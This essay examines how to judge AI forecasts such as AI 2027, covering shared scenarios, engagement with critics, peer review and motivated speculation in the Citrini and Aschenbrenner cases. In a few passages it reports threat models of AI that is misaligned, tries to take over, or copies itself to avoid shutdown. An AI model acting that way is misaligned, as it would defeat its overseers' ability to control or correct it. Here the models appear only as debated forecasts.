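Climate researchers have gone further and agreed on whole scenarios. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways describe five ways society could develop this century without new climate policies. In one, countries move towards sustainability; in another, they split into rival regions; in a third, their economies grow quickly using fossil fuels. Each pathway includes figures for population, education, urbanisation and economic growth.

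Researchers combine these pathways with different levels of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. For example, SSP2-4.5 combines the middle pathway with a forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre in 2100. If two climate models produce different temperatures for SSP2-4.5, the difference comes from the models, because both used the same emissions. Because the scenarios are shared, researchers can also combine studies of harvests and floods, and economists can compare the cost of meeting the same climate target in a cooperative world and a divided one.

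Readers can rarely compare AI scenarios to see the effect of a single assumption. AI 2027 and a more sceptical scenario may differ in their assumptions about computing power, research speed, company behaviour and politics, so readers can't easily tell which assumption leads to the different ending.

Shared scenarios can still mislead. An older set, the Representative Concentration Pathways, included a high-emissions case called RCP8.5, with a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. It assumed a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Its developers meant it to represent the high end, about the 90th percentile, of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. But many scientific papers and news stories called it "business as usual", as if it were the most likely result of carrying on unchanged.

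In *Nature* in 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised the treatment of RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, as the most likely outcome. They pointed out that its emissions would require roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year, because total emissions up to then had matched it closely and they considered it useful for planning up to 2050. The two sides disagreed about how useful the scenario was, but a scenario can be useful for planning without being the most likely one.

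AI 2027 invites the same misreading by putting its modal year in the title. Experts can make this mistake too, as they did with RCP8.5, even though thousands of them use that scenario. A common set of AI scenarios should therefore include, next to each name, how likely its authors consider the scenario, or a note that they have not judged this.

### Common scenarios and indicators for AI

A small set of shared definitions is already in use. Researchers from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the FRI and several universities gave the same descriptions of AI progress by 2030 to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. Futurism reports that the economists gave a 47% chance to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of American adults who have or seek a job to fall from about 62% to 59.3% by 2030. Asking about each scenario's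 likelihood and its effects separately lets an economist who doubts that AI will progress quickly still estimate what would happen if it did.

The scenarios provide far fewer shared inputs than climate research has. They describe what AI can do, but they don't supply common figures for chips, electricity or government policy that other researchers could put into their own models.

Sarma and colleagues instead propose shared indicators that would tell governments when to reconsider their plans. One is AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and another is AI "substantially" automating more than 50% of AI research. They also want AI companies to measure this automation in a standard way, which may require an industry agreement because no company wants to be the only one to reveal its numbers.

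*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) offers a possible standard, a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its AI research and development is at AL3, "AI collaborates", or higher. But in August 2026 it estimated that its Claude models lead only 26% of the work, which is AL4. Sarma and colleagues' 50% trigger has therefore been met if "substantially automated" means AL3, but is still far from met if it means AL4. They need to define the term before a government can act on their indicator.

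The companies also count different things. OpenAI reports 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday in its research organisation. Nobody can convert this into a share of work at AL3 or AL4, so the two figures don't show which company is further ahead. Anthropic's ratings come from its own models, which is another reason to want an outside body to do the measuring.

### What fixed terms can miss

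A definition written today may not fit the AI of 2030. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus criteria requires "a single unified software system". A company might automate its research with thousands of specialised agents, none of which could pass all the tests alone. The official answer could then still be "not yet" even though the consequences people feared or hoped for had begun.

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that companies end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to published tests, and that any fixed test covers only a narrow part of intelligence. It proposes letting a judge design a work task that the AI hasn't seen. This could reveal abilities and weaknesses that nobody thought of when the test began. But if every judge sets a different task, it's hard to compare a pass in 2028 with a failure in 2026.

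Forecasters can reduce this problem by keeping an old question open under its original wording and adding new ones beside it. Quietly changing the old definition would hide any difference between the answers. If the answers diverge, for example because AI does most office work but still fails the robotics test, forecasters learn something about what kind of AI has arrived.

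## Have the authors answered critics from outside their circle?

Shared definitions let outsiders say exactly where they disagree with a forecast. But their objections only help if the authors hear them and are willing to change the forecast. A group that mostly hears from people who share its assumptions can correct hundreds of small mistakes without ever questioning whether those assumptions are wrong.

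Readers can't see how open-minded a group is, but they can look for these signs:

| Sign of insularity | Sign of real engagement |
|---|---|
| The reviewers share the authors' main assumptions | Someone other than the authors chose some of the critics |
| Most citations lead to one community | The authors cite the best work of people who disagree |
| The authors leave out rival theories | The authors describe rival theories in a way that their supporters would accept |
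| The authors answer only friendly objections | The authors publish hostile objections and say what they changed in response |

None of these signs shows whether a forecast is correct. An insular group can be right, and authors don't have to change a claim just because someone dislikes it. Insularity matters because agreement among reviewers who learned about AI from the same few writers is weaker evidence than agreement among reviewers who formed their views independently.

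### Who reviewed AI 2027

According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027 before publication, and the group thanks about 80 of them by name. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek and Gary Marcus. Many of the others work on AI safety or forecasting, or belong to the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the greatest risks to humanity.

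A name on the list doesn't mean that the reviewer was convinced. Marcus, for example, publicly criticised the scenario soon after it appeared. The list doesn't show what he or anyone else objected to in the drafts, or what the authors changed as a result.

Parts of a scenario can also go unchecked even when it has many reviewers. The team sent the timelines supplement to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but later said almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. The FutureSearch forecasters did read it, but the team mainly wanted their estimates for the model's inputs and didn't specifically ask about its structure. Nobody raised the problems that titotal later found.

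Critics from inside the circle can still be useful. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) is a personal essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. The researcher argues that OpenBrain's lead is too large, because employees change companies and talk at parties. This was a good criticism, and the AI Futures Project later wrote a version with a much closer race. The researcher also considers the slowdown ending far too optimistic. But someone who already expects people to lose control of AI within a few years is unlikely to test the assumptions behind that expectation.

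To attract other critics, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for an argument that would have led the authors to write a substantially different scenario. A high-quality alternative scenario could earn $2,500, and the authors offered to bet on their forecasts. In *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*, the project welcomes an early alternative, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by a writer called Yitzi.

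The payments to titotal and Peter Johnson show that the authors meant the offer seriously. However, the authors judge the entries themselves, and the largest prize is for writing a scenario, so a critic who thinks scenarios are a bad way to study the future has nothing to enter.

### Should AI 2027 have gone through peer review?

The economist Tyler Cowen praised titotal's audit and said it vindicated his longtime argument that warnings about AI doom need formal models and traditional peer review. In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to experts the authors didn't choose, who usually stay anonymous. The editor then decides whether the authors have dealt with the experts' objections.

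Zvi Mowshowitz, one of AI 2027's named reviewers, called this demand absurd. In his view, titotal's audit was the peer review, because a qualified stranger had checked the model in public and the authors had responded. But titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and looked at the model only because the scenario kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. This kind of review therefore comes after many readers have made up their minds, and less famous work may never get it.

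One of Mowshowitz's readers defended journals because an anonymous referee could have criticised AI 2027's model before publication without worrying about offending anyone. The reader argued that most people who read the scenario will never see the audit and couldn't check the model themselves. They see many pages of serious-looking supplements and assume that the authors know what they are doing.

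A journal's approval doesn't guarantee a careful check. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse* (2025), dynomight describes authors who write in obscure language, cite anyone who might review them and hide every flaw. Unpaid, distracted reviewers then skim the paper. This is a caricature, but it's a fair warning about peer review. A referee might have noticed titotal's 45-month limit and still have missed the programming error.

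Journals are also slow. The Forecasting Research Institute released a report on disagreements about AI risk in March 2024. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared 21 months later, in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*. Some of that time may have gone into rewriting, but the same delay would have pushed AI 2027's publication to January 2027, after the first half of its story was due to happen.

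A reader who works in climate science suggested, as a compromise, publishing comments from experts, including sceptics, alongside the scenario. Kokotajlo called this a good idea and said the group might try some version of it. Publishing comments this way would be much faster than going through a journal and would also show readers what the experts disagree about. AI 2027 would probably have benefited more from one hostile modeller examining the timelines code for two weeks than from another hundred readers of the story.

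### Krier's objections to Plan A

In July 2026, Séb Krier, a much less sympathetic critic who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published nine objections to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. *Plan A* recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by about ten years, limit computing power and make AI companies publish their research. The group answered all nine objections in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026).

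Krier thinks the plan shows that AI safety has a "monoculture" problem, because it describes the kind of good future that one particular community would imagine. It reminded him of a plan that a prominent safety organisation described to him in 2018, when he worked for the British government. Under that plan, researchers would solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) and give the solution to the United Nations to apply everywhere.

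The authors replied that Plan A is nothing like that, because private companies would work on alignment in their own ways and regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research. They also asked where else Krier had seen anyone seriously propose "total research transparency", their name for the publication requirement. This is a good answer to the claim that the plan is old, but not to the charge of a monoculture, because a group can invent new policies while all its members share the same assumptions about AI.

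Krier also dislikes the scenario format. He says it locks readers into the authors' assumptions and mixes what will happen with what should happen, and that its detail makes the whole seem more coherent than it is. He thinks it's easy to write a scenario that favours a chosen outcome. The authors disagreed, saying they often had to drop ideas that contradicted another part of the plan. They admitted mixing description and recommendation more than they would have liked, and pointed to a separate list of assumptions meant to help.

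Writing a scenario forces the writer to make its parts fit together. This is useful, but it doesn't make the assumptions true, and a coherent story can mislead readers, as in the Linda experiments. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander defends the format differently, as a minimum standard for other proposals. Someone who wants to ban data centres, for example, should also have to say where that policy leads and whether the result is as good as Plan A. This argument supports writing scenarios, but it doesn't make any particular scenario more credible.

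Krier's most important objection is to the authors' picture of AI, which he calls the "Sand God" view. He says they assume that very capable AI will be a single entity with its own drives, that it will be misaligned and that it will try to take over. He doesn't deny that AI could become extremely capable, but he thinks it could take other forms, and he recommends the researcher Eric Drexler's work.

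The authors replied that people in AI companies also talk about the goals of AI systems because it helps them predict the systems' behaviour. They added that their scenario has many AIs with different goals, and that they expect capability to rise smoothly over months or years. These corrections are useful, but the authors didn't discuss Drexler's theory, and they described their own main write-up on AI goals as mostly out of date. Readers therefore get little help from the reply in comparing the two views.

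The other six objections and replies were, in short:

| Krier's objection | The authors' reply |
|---|---|
| A large plan made in advance leaves too little room for trial and error | The plan adds ten years of trial and error, with the evidence in public |
| Tools such as taps on data-centre networks could help a repressive state | The American government can already see into data centres, and the taps would let others see too |
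| The plan assumes that AI will transform the economy much too quickly | The group has explained its reasons at length, and Krier doesn't engage with them |
| China has little reason to agree and wouldn't open its regulators to the public | The current situation is terrible for China, and its leaders will come to see this |
| Forced publication removes the incentive to invent better algorithms | This is intended, because nobody can undo a discovery |
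| People are already developing many of the proposed safeguards | That is a point in the plan's favour |

The reply about China explains why its leaders might want a deal, but not why they would let the public watch their regulators.

### Misrepresentation or disagreement?

The authors accused Krier of seriously misrepresenting the plan, and on one point his own quotation shows they were right. He wrote that they see the lack of a worldwide central planner as a fundamental problem. But in the passage he quoted, they state only the fact that "there isn't a central planner with authority to regulate AI worldwide". They say they meant this as a limit the plan has to work within.

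The authors' second complaint is weaker. Krier wrote that they favour "de facto" nationalisation, and they replied that the plan doesn't nationalise AI companies, as he would know if he had read it. The companies would stay private, but the government would limit their computing power, ban some of their research and make them publish their algorithms. "De facto" nationalisation means control without formal ownership, so private ownership doesn't refute Krier. The two sides disagree about how much control amounts to nationalisation.

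Several readers noticed this difference. One counted 16 quotations in the list of false representations and asked which were only disagreements. An author answered that all of them were misleading to some degree and that he was too busy to sort them. Another reader found the response so angry that it made Krier look better.

The same author suggested that most of the dispute was about whether AGI and superintelligence are "real". One reader replied that he believed in both and still doubted the plan. Another pointed out that people can expect superintelligence without expecting very fast economic change. Authors who assume that no critic believes in powerful AI will overlook those who do but disagree about its effects.

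The discussion produced some corrections. The author accepted that the plan gives governments a larger role in AI, which is a disadvantage for anyone who expects governments to use that role badly. He also admitted that a paragraph about auditing was somewhat misleading, because people would need AI's help to inspect much of the training data.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) was a friendlier critique and got a warmer answer. It begins with two things the critic likes about the plan, then separates reasons the plan might fail by its own standards from reasons its success might destroy things the critic values. In reply, one of the plan's authors called the critique thoughtful and offered to adopt a better design for international governance if the critic had one.

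The AI Futures Project therefore answers hostile objections as well as friendly ones, but it seems to learn more from the friendly ones. This is understandable, since Krier had called parts of the plan absurd, but hostile critics are often the ones who question basic assumptions. Sympathetic readers also can't predict every objection. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that he listed the ten main objections and that a large share of the responses to his open thread raised others.

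### What happened when opponents wrote together

The AI Futures Project had already responded better to a rival theory. In April 2025, the month AI 2027 appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Kokotajlo and Lifland debated them, and the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that even advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy.

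In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen and Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the two teams together and drafted an article, which they rewrote until everyone accepted it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best humans but faster and more cheaply.

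| What both teams accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology before strong AGI | The AI 2027 team thinks it may stop being normal slightly earlier |
| Strong AGI within ten years would not be normal | The AI 2027 team thinks automated research will probably produce it by then; Kapoor and Narayanan think it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Kapoor and Narayanan think this says little about real jobs; the AI 2027 team considers some benchmarks important evidence |
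| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Kapoor and Narayanan expect such failures to last much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | The AI 2027 team expects something far more important soon afterwards |
| Nobody has solved alignment | The AI 2027 team thinks other ways of controlling AI will fail once it is superhuman |
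| Today's AI should not control critical systems | The AI 2027 team might allow it later, with strong evidence of safety |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Kapoor and Narayanan think real-world limits would prevent an explosion |

The teams also want independent audits, whistleblower protection and more transparency from AI companies. They agree that governments need more technical experts and that wider use of AI is generally good.

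This format prevented much of what went wrong in the Krier exchange. Both teams had to approve the text, so each would notice if the other misdescribed its position. Carlini, who belonged to neither team, organised the work.

Neither team gave up its main view, however, and their agreement about the near future makes it harder to tell who is right. High benchmark scores in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, fit both theories. Kapoor and colleagues therefore planned to develop measurements that could distinguish the two futures. Kapoor and Narayanan have already said that their own theory is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

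### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an earlier experiment, in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long, careful discussion can bring opponents closer together. The experiment was an adversarial collaboration, a joint project by people who disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related risks. The concerned group had eleven such experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these tasks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

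They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) gives these medians:

| Question | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
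| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, or a severe fall in population or well-being, because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap on the main question shrank by about five percentage points, but not all of that was due to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

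The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so a failure to listen doesn't explain their remaining disagreement. They agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

The two groups disagreed partly because they started from different observations. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from how many large animals died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

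The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030. For example, someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance might lower this to about 6% if a certain event happens and raise it to about 30% if it doesn't. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the researchers expected the answer to reduce a typical gap between estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The participants disagreed mainly about things that the next few years won't settle, as did the people who wrote the joint article.

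The participants also expected to change their minds if their peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the main reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests there is important new evidence. But if people follow their peers, a group whose members mostly trust one another could stay wrong for a long time.

### Sceptics have circles too

Sceptics should have to pass the same tests. Krier criticised Plan A's economic model but said he had no time to go into its details, and he misread the sentence about a central planner. He recommended that societies keep relying on trial and error, except for a few risks such as biosecurity. The AI Futures Project fairly complained that he didn't ask whether the problems he found would be worse without the plan.

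Kapoor and Narayanan do better, since they debated their opponents in public and helped write the joint article. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, also warns that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. But they published their original essay through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, not in a scientific journal. Anyone who dismisses AI 2027 because it didn't go through traditional peer review should hold that essay to the same standard.

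Journals can be closed circles too. The economist Jakub Growiec reports in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* that journal editors rejected a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner seven times without sending it to a reviewer. The paper was about economic growth and the risk that AI destroys humanity, and audiences at several conferences had received it well. One of the journals was *Futures*, which specialises in the study of the future. The editors may have had good reasons, and conference audiences can be too polite. But sceptics who point out that few papers on AI catastrophe pass peer review should also ask how many reached a reviewer.

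## How can speculation that serves a motive be recognised?

Speculation is motivated when an author prefers a conclusion because it serves their finances, status, policy goals or identity, and then looks selectively for support. Even authors who answer every critic may do this, and they may be entirely sincere, since people rarely notice that they check unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence.

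Open advocacy is different because readers know what the author wants and can allow for it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, openly recommends a policy. Honest error is also different, because the author has no reason to protect it. The programming error in AI 2027's timelines model made the dates too early, which suited the year in the title, but the authors corrected it and paid the critic. Readers can rarely tell from a single error whether a motive caused it, so they should look for a pattern.

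### Signs in the text

Every forecast contains judgement calls, such as which data to leave out or how far to adjust a trend. If an author makes five independent calls, each equally likely to favour either side, all five will favour the author's conclusion only once in 32 times. Real choices are seldom independent, and sometimes the evidence does favour one side, so adjustments that all point one way are a reason to check each of them but don't prove that a motive shaped them.

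AI 2027 gives a mixed result on this test. Correcting its simpler model moved Lifland's median later, so the original mistakes mostly favoured early dates. But the critics who found them doubted the early dates and were looking for such mistakes. Lifland had also chosen a later date than either of his models gave, which a forecaster intent on 2027 would have had little reason to do.

Another sign is that the author applies a strict test only to opposing evidence. For example, an author might dismiss an unwelcome benchmark because it doesn't resemble real work, then rely on another with the same weakness. Readers can catch this by applying the author's objections to the author's own sources.

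Caveats may also be missing from the places most people see, such as the title, summary and interviews. Authors may not disclose shares they own or who pays them. They may also name no result that would count against their thesis, for example by treating fast progress as proof that AI is dangerous and slow progress as proof that companies are hiding something.

### Citrini Research's crisis of 2028

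On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, an essay that many readers know as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo from June 30, 2028. In its scenario, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

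In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers earn less and cut more jobs to protect their profits. Software firms then default on their loans, and the losses reach life insurers. Investors start to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market because even reliable borrowers have lost their incomes.

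The essay calls itself "a scenario, not a prediction" and gives no probabilities. The authors end by saying that some of it certainly won't happen, but that they are equally certain AI will keep accelerating and human intelligence will lose some of its value. That is a forecast, though without a date or a number, and the authors would not be wrong if nothing else in the essay happened. Yet the essay includes invented Bloomberg and Financial Times headlines, and names real companies with their stock market symbols. In one headline, the software company ServiceNow's shares fall 18% in October 2026. Such details can make a story seem more probable, as in the Linda experiments, even to careful readers who wouldn't mistake it for news.

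Money and policy could both have been motives. *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Citrini Research's founder, James van Geelen, had recently claimed his own portfolio was up more than 200% since May 2023. His co-author, Alap Shah, is chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management. An investor who had bet against the companies in the essay would profit if their shares fell. The essay doesn't disclose whether either man had positions in those companies, though one sentence would have been enough to do so. The omission isn't evidence that they did.

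Shah was open about his policy aim. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reports that within two days of the essay's publication he called for a tax on gains from AI. One of the government's proposals in the essay is a similar tax. In the Bloomberg interview he also described a much milder case, in which employers cut 5% of white-collar workers. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs by the essay's figure, so even if none of those cut found other work, unemployment would rise by about 2.5 percentage points from a little over 4% at the time, which would still leave it far below the essay's 10.2%.

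Shares in software firms and other companies that the essay mentions fell on the Monday after it was published. *Bearish blog post batters the market* (Arender, 2026) says the essay "seemingly" caused the sell-off. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says the dip may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction, but adds that fears about AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year. The fall in share prices shows that investors were worried, but it doesn't show that the essay's economics was right.

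### What the economists disputed

The scenario quickly drew criticism. The critics listed in *The Convergence Problem* include Paul Krugman, who compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, Noah Smith, who called the scenario "just a scary story", and Mike Konczal, who used formal models of the whole economy to examine its claims about income distribution. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply by Flight (2026), *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which used current economic data against the scenario, according to Fortune (2026). Citadel Securities has interests in financial markets too, so its reply deserves the same scrutiny as the essay.

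Much of the dispute concerns what the essay calls "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Lichtenberg objects that when companies save on wages, goods become cheaper, households have more money for other things, and new industries grow to meet that demand. Farming once provided 30% to 40% of American jobs and now provides 2% to 5%, without leaving everyone else out of work.

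In the essay's example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Of the $30 million that workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers, and the rest goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices. Total demand falls only if the recipients spend less of this money than the workers did. That is plausible, since rich people save a larger share of their income, but the size of the fall depends on how much less they spend, which the essay doesn't estimate.

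They do answer the argument from history. They write that new industries used to create jobs because each new job needed a person, whereas AI will also get better at the jobs displaced workers would move to. The main question is whether AI can do most of the new work too. If it can, the history of farming is a poor guide to what comes next, but if people keep an advantage in enough of that work, the downward spiral has a limit.

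One of the essay's numbers also needs an extreme assumption. The essay claims that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%, and that white-collar workers account for about 75% of that spending. But if 2% of those workers, with average spending, stopped all discretionary purchases, the direct loss would be only 1.5%. A loss of 3% to 4% requires that the people who lose their jobs spend much more than the average white-collar worker, or that their frightened colleagues cut back as well. The essay describes both, and both make the crisis worse.

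*The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) copies the format of a pessimistic memo, including its dates, but reaches the opposite result, with unemployment at 3.1%. Bloch argues that the pessimists' assumptions about technology and jobs have failed every test for two centuries. Both memos read smoothly, but they can't both be good predictions, so a reader has to compare their assumptions about new jobs and spending.

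### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting very rapid AI progress, in June 2024. *Ex-OpenAI researcher built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Financial Express) says he raised a reported $225 million the next month for a hedge fund of the same name. The essay became the fund's investment thesis. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes the fund's bets on electricity suppliers and Bitcoin miners, which stood to gain if AI companies needed enormous amounts of power.

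Aschenbrenner's essay came before his fund, so the fund's profits can't explain why he originally believed in rapid progress. But the two were only weeks apart, so he may have had the fund in mind while writing. Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026) reports that he later said almost all his own wealth was in the fund. This suggests he is sincere, because someone who only pretended to believe would keep his money elsewhere. It also gives him a strong reason not to change his mind.

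In late July, Aschenbrenner told investors about the fund's 439% gain in the first half of 2026 and asked them for more capital by August 1, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Within days, AI shares fell, the fund's banks demanded cash, and the fund had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to Citadel, a rival hedge fund. CNBC put the fund's assets at $45 billion before the collapse and about $10 billion afterwards, while Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’* cites about $30 billion and $8 billion from the New York Times. The SEC, the American markets regulator, then made inquiries, though Fortune (2026) notes that these don't mean a firm is the focus of an investigation and can end without enforcement action.

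The collapse doesn't refute the essay. The Decoder points out that the data centres and power plants he predicted were being built, and blames the collapse on his borrowing. An investor who borrows two dollars for every dollar of his own loses everything when prices fall by a third, even if they triple the year after. For the same reason, the 439% gain didn't prove the essay right.

The fund's results also show how easily a motive can guide the choice of a number. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) explains that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, because £100 had grown to £539 before falling to about £189. An admirer could accurately quote the 439% gain, and a critic the 65% loss.

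Aschenbrenner's more recent forecasts deserve more suspicion than the original essay. In his letter to investors about the third quarter, he predicted "a civilization of alien geniuses" in 2028 unless AI is banned, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, a Hong Kong news report. In the same letter, he told them that the opportunities now had the highest potential return in the fund's lifetime. He also called Anthropic "shockingly cheap". Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that his fund held an estimated $5 billion stake in the company and that he was considering raising more outside money in 2027. In July, he was about to marry the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, according to Financial Express.

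His fund projected that Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion on more cautious assumptions. Analysts expected revenue of $130 billion for 2027 as a whole. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a growing company's annualised revenue in December is higher than its revenue for the year, but a cautious case more than three times the analysts' figure still needs a good explanation. The stake is publicly known, so the letter is more like open advocacy than a forecast with a hidden motive, but a reader who sees only the forecast in a headline won't know about the stake.

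### What a motive does to the evidence

An endorsement is less informative when the person giving it benefits from being believed. Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI a 30% chance of being true. An independent expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the expert's endorsement raises the reader's estimate to 63%. A fund manager who profits when people believe the claim might endorse it 98% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so his endorsement raises the estimate to only 34%.

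The estimate doesn't fall below 30%, because he would still be slightly more likely to endorse a true claim than a false one. His support is therefore not evidence against the claim. Statements against the speaker's interest can be especially informative. If he rejected the claim, the estimate would drop to 4%, compared with 10% after a rejection by the independent expert.

Readers need to trust a forecaster much less when others can run the calculation. For example, titotal could test AI 2027's code without knowing its authors' motives, and the code would have contained the same errors even if they had no ulterior motive.

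### Executives, campaigners and sceptics

Leaders of AI companies gain money and influence when people expect their products to transform the world. But NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that in September 2026, comments by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman made investors worry about a slowdown in AI development. Altman also said that listing OpenAI on the stock market that year would be "ill-advised". Both men seemed to be speaking against their financial interests, so their comments deserve more weight than a promise of rapid growth would.

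Even a call for caution can serve an interest. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Kokotajlo said he had realised while writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI that once one company pulls ahead, its rivals have a reason to demand safety rules that would slow it. Warnings about an AI's power can also advertise the AI. Readers can check for such motives by asking what the speaker's own company would lose under the proposal.

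Kokotajlo was disappointed by optimistic essays from Altman and Amodei. He thought Altman said too little about how to make AI safe and who would control it, and that Amodei assumed AI would do what people want. An author who describes the benefits in detail and assumes away the hardest problem may be protecting a conclusion. Kokotajlo has interests too, including a reputation that depends partly on his forecasts and, since July 2026, a plan to promote. It counts in his favour that in 2025 he moved his forecast dates later, even though earlier dates would have made his warnings seem more urgent.

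A campaign group that wants to pause AI may attract more members and donations when disaster seems close. A group that wants faster development has the opposite incentive. With either, it helps to check whether the group ever publishes evidence that weakens its case, and whether its demand stays the same when the reasons for it change. A group that wanted a pause because AI was advancing too fast, and still wants one after progress has stalled, should explain why.

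Professional sceptics sell books, newsletters and talks, and some have built an identity on seeing through the hype. They can show that they are open to evidence by naming in advance an AI achievement that would change their minds, and by not demanding more once it happens. Kapoor and Narayanan have done the first of these by saying that recursive self-improvement would count against their theory.

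Olson (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, advises putting evidence such as productivity statistics, hiring rates and careful studies before testimony, which is good advice for all these groups. She adds that OpenAI's own leaders didn't expect ChatGPT to start a market boom, so insiders can misjudge even their own products. But she concludes that AI's impact will be "uneven, gradual and impossible to predict", though nobody can know that it will be gradual if it is impossible to predict.

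### Testing a suspected bias

People sometimes accuse AI forecasters of predicting that AI will arrive just in time for them to see it, perhaps because they hope it will save them from death. The writer Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of 257 predictions about AI, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and compared those dates with the predictors' life expectancies.

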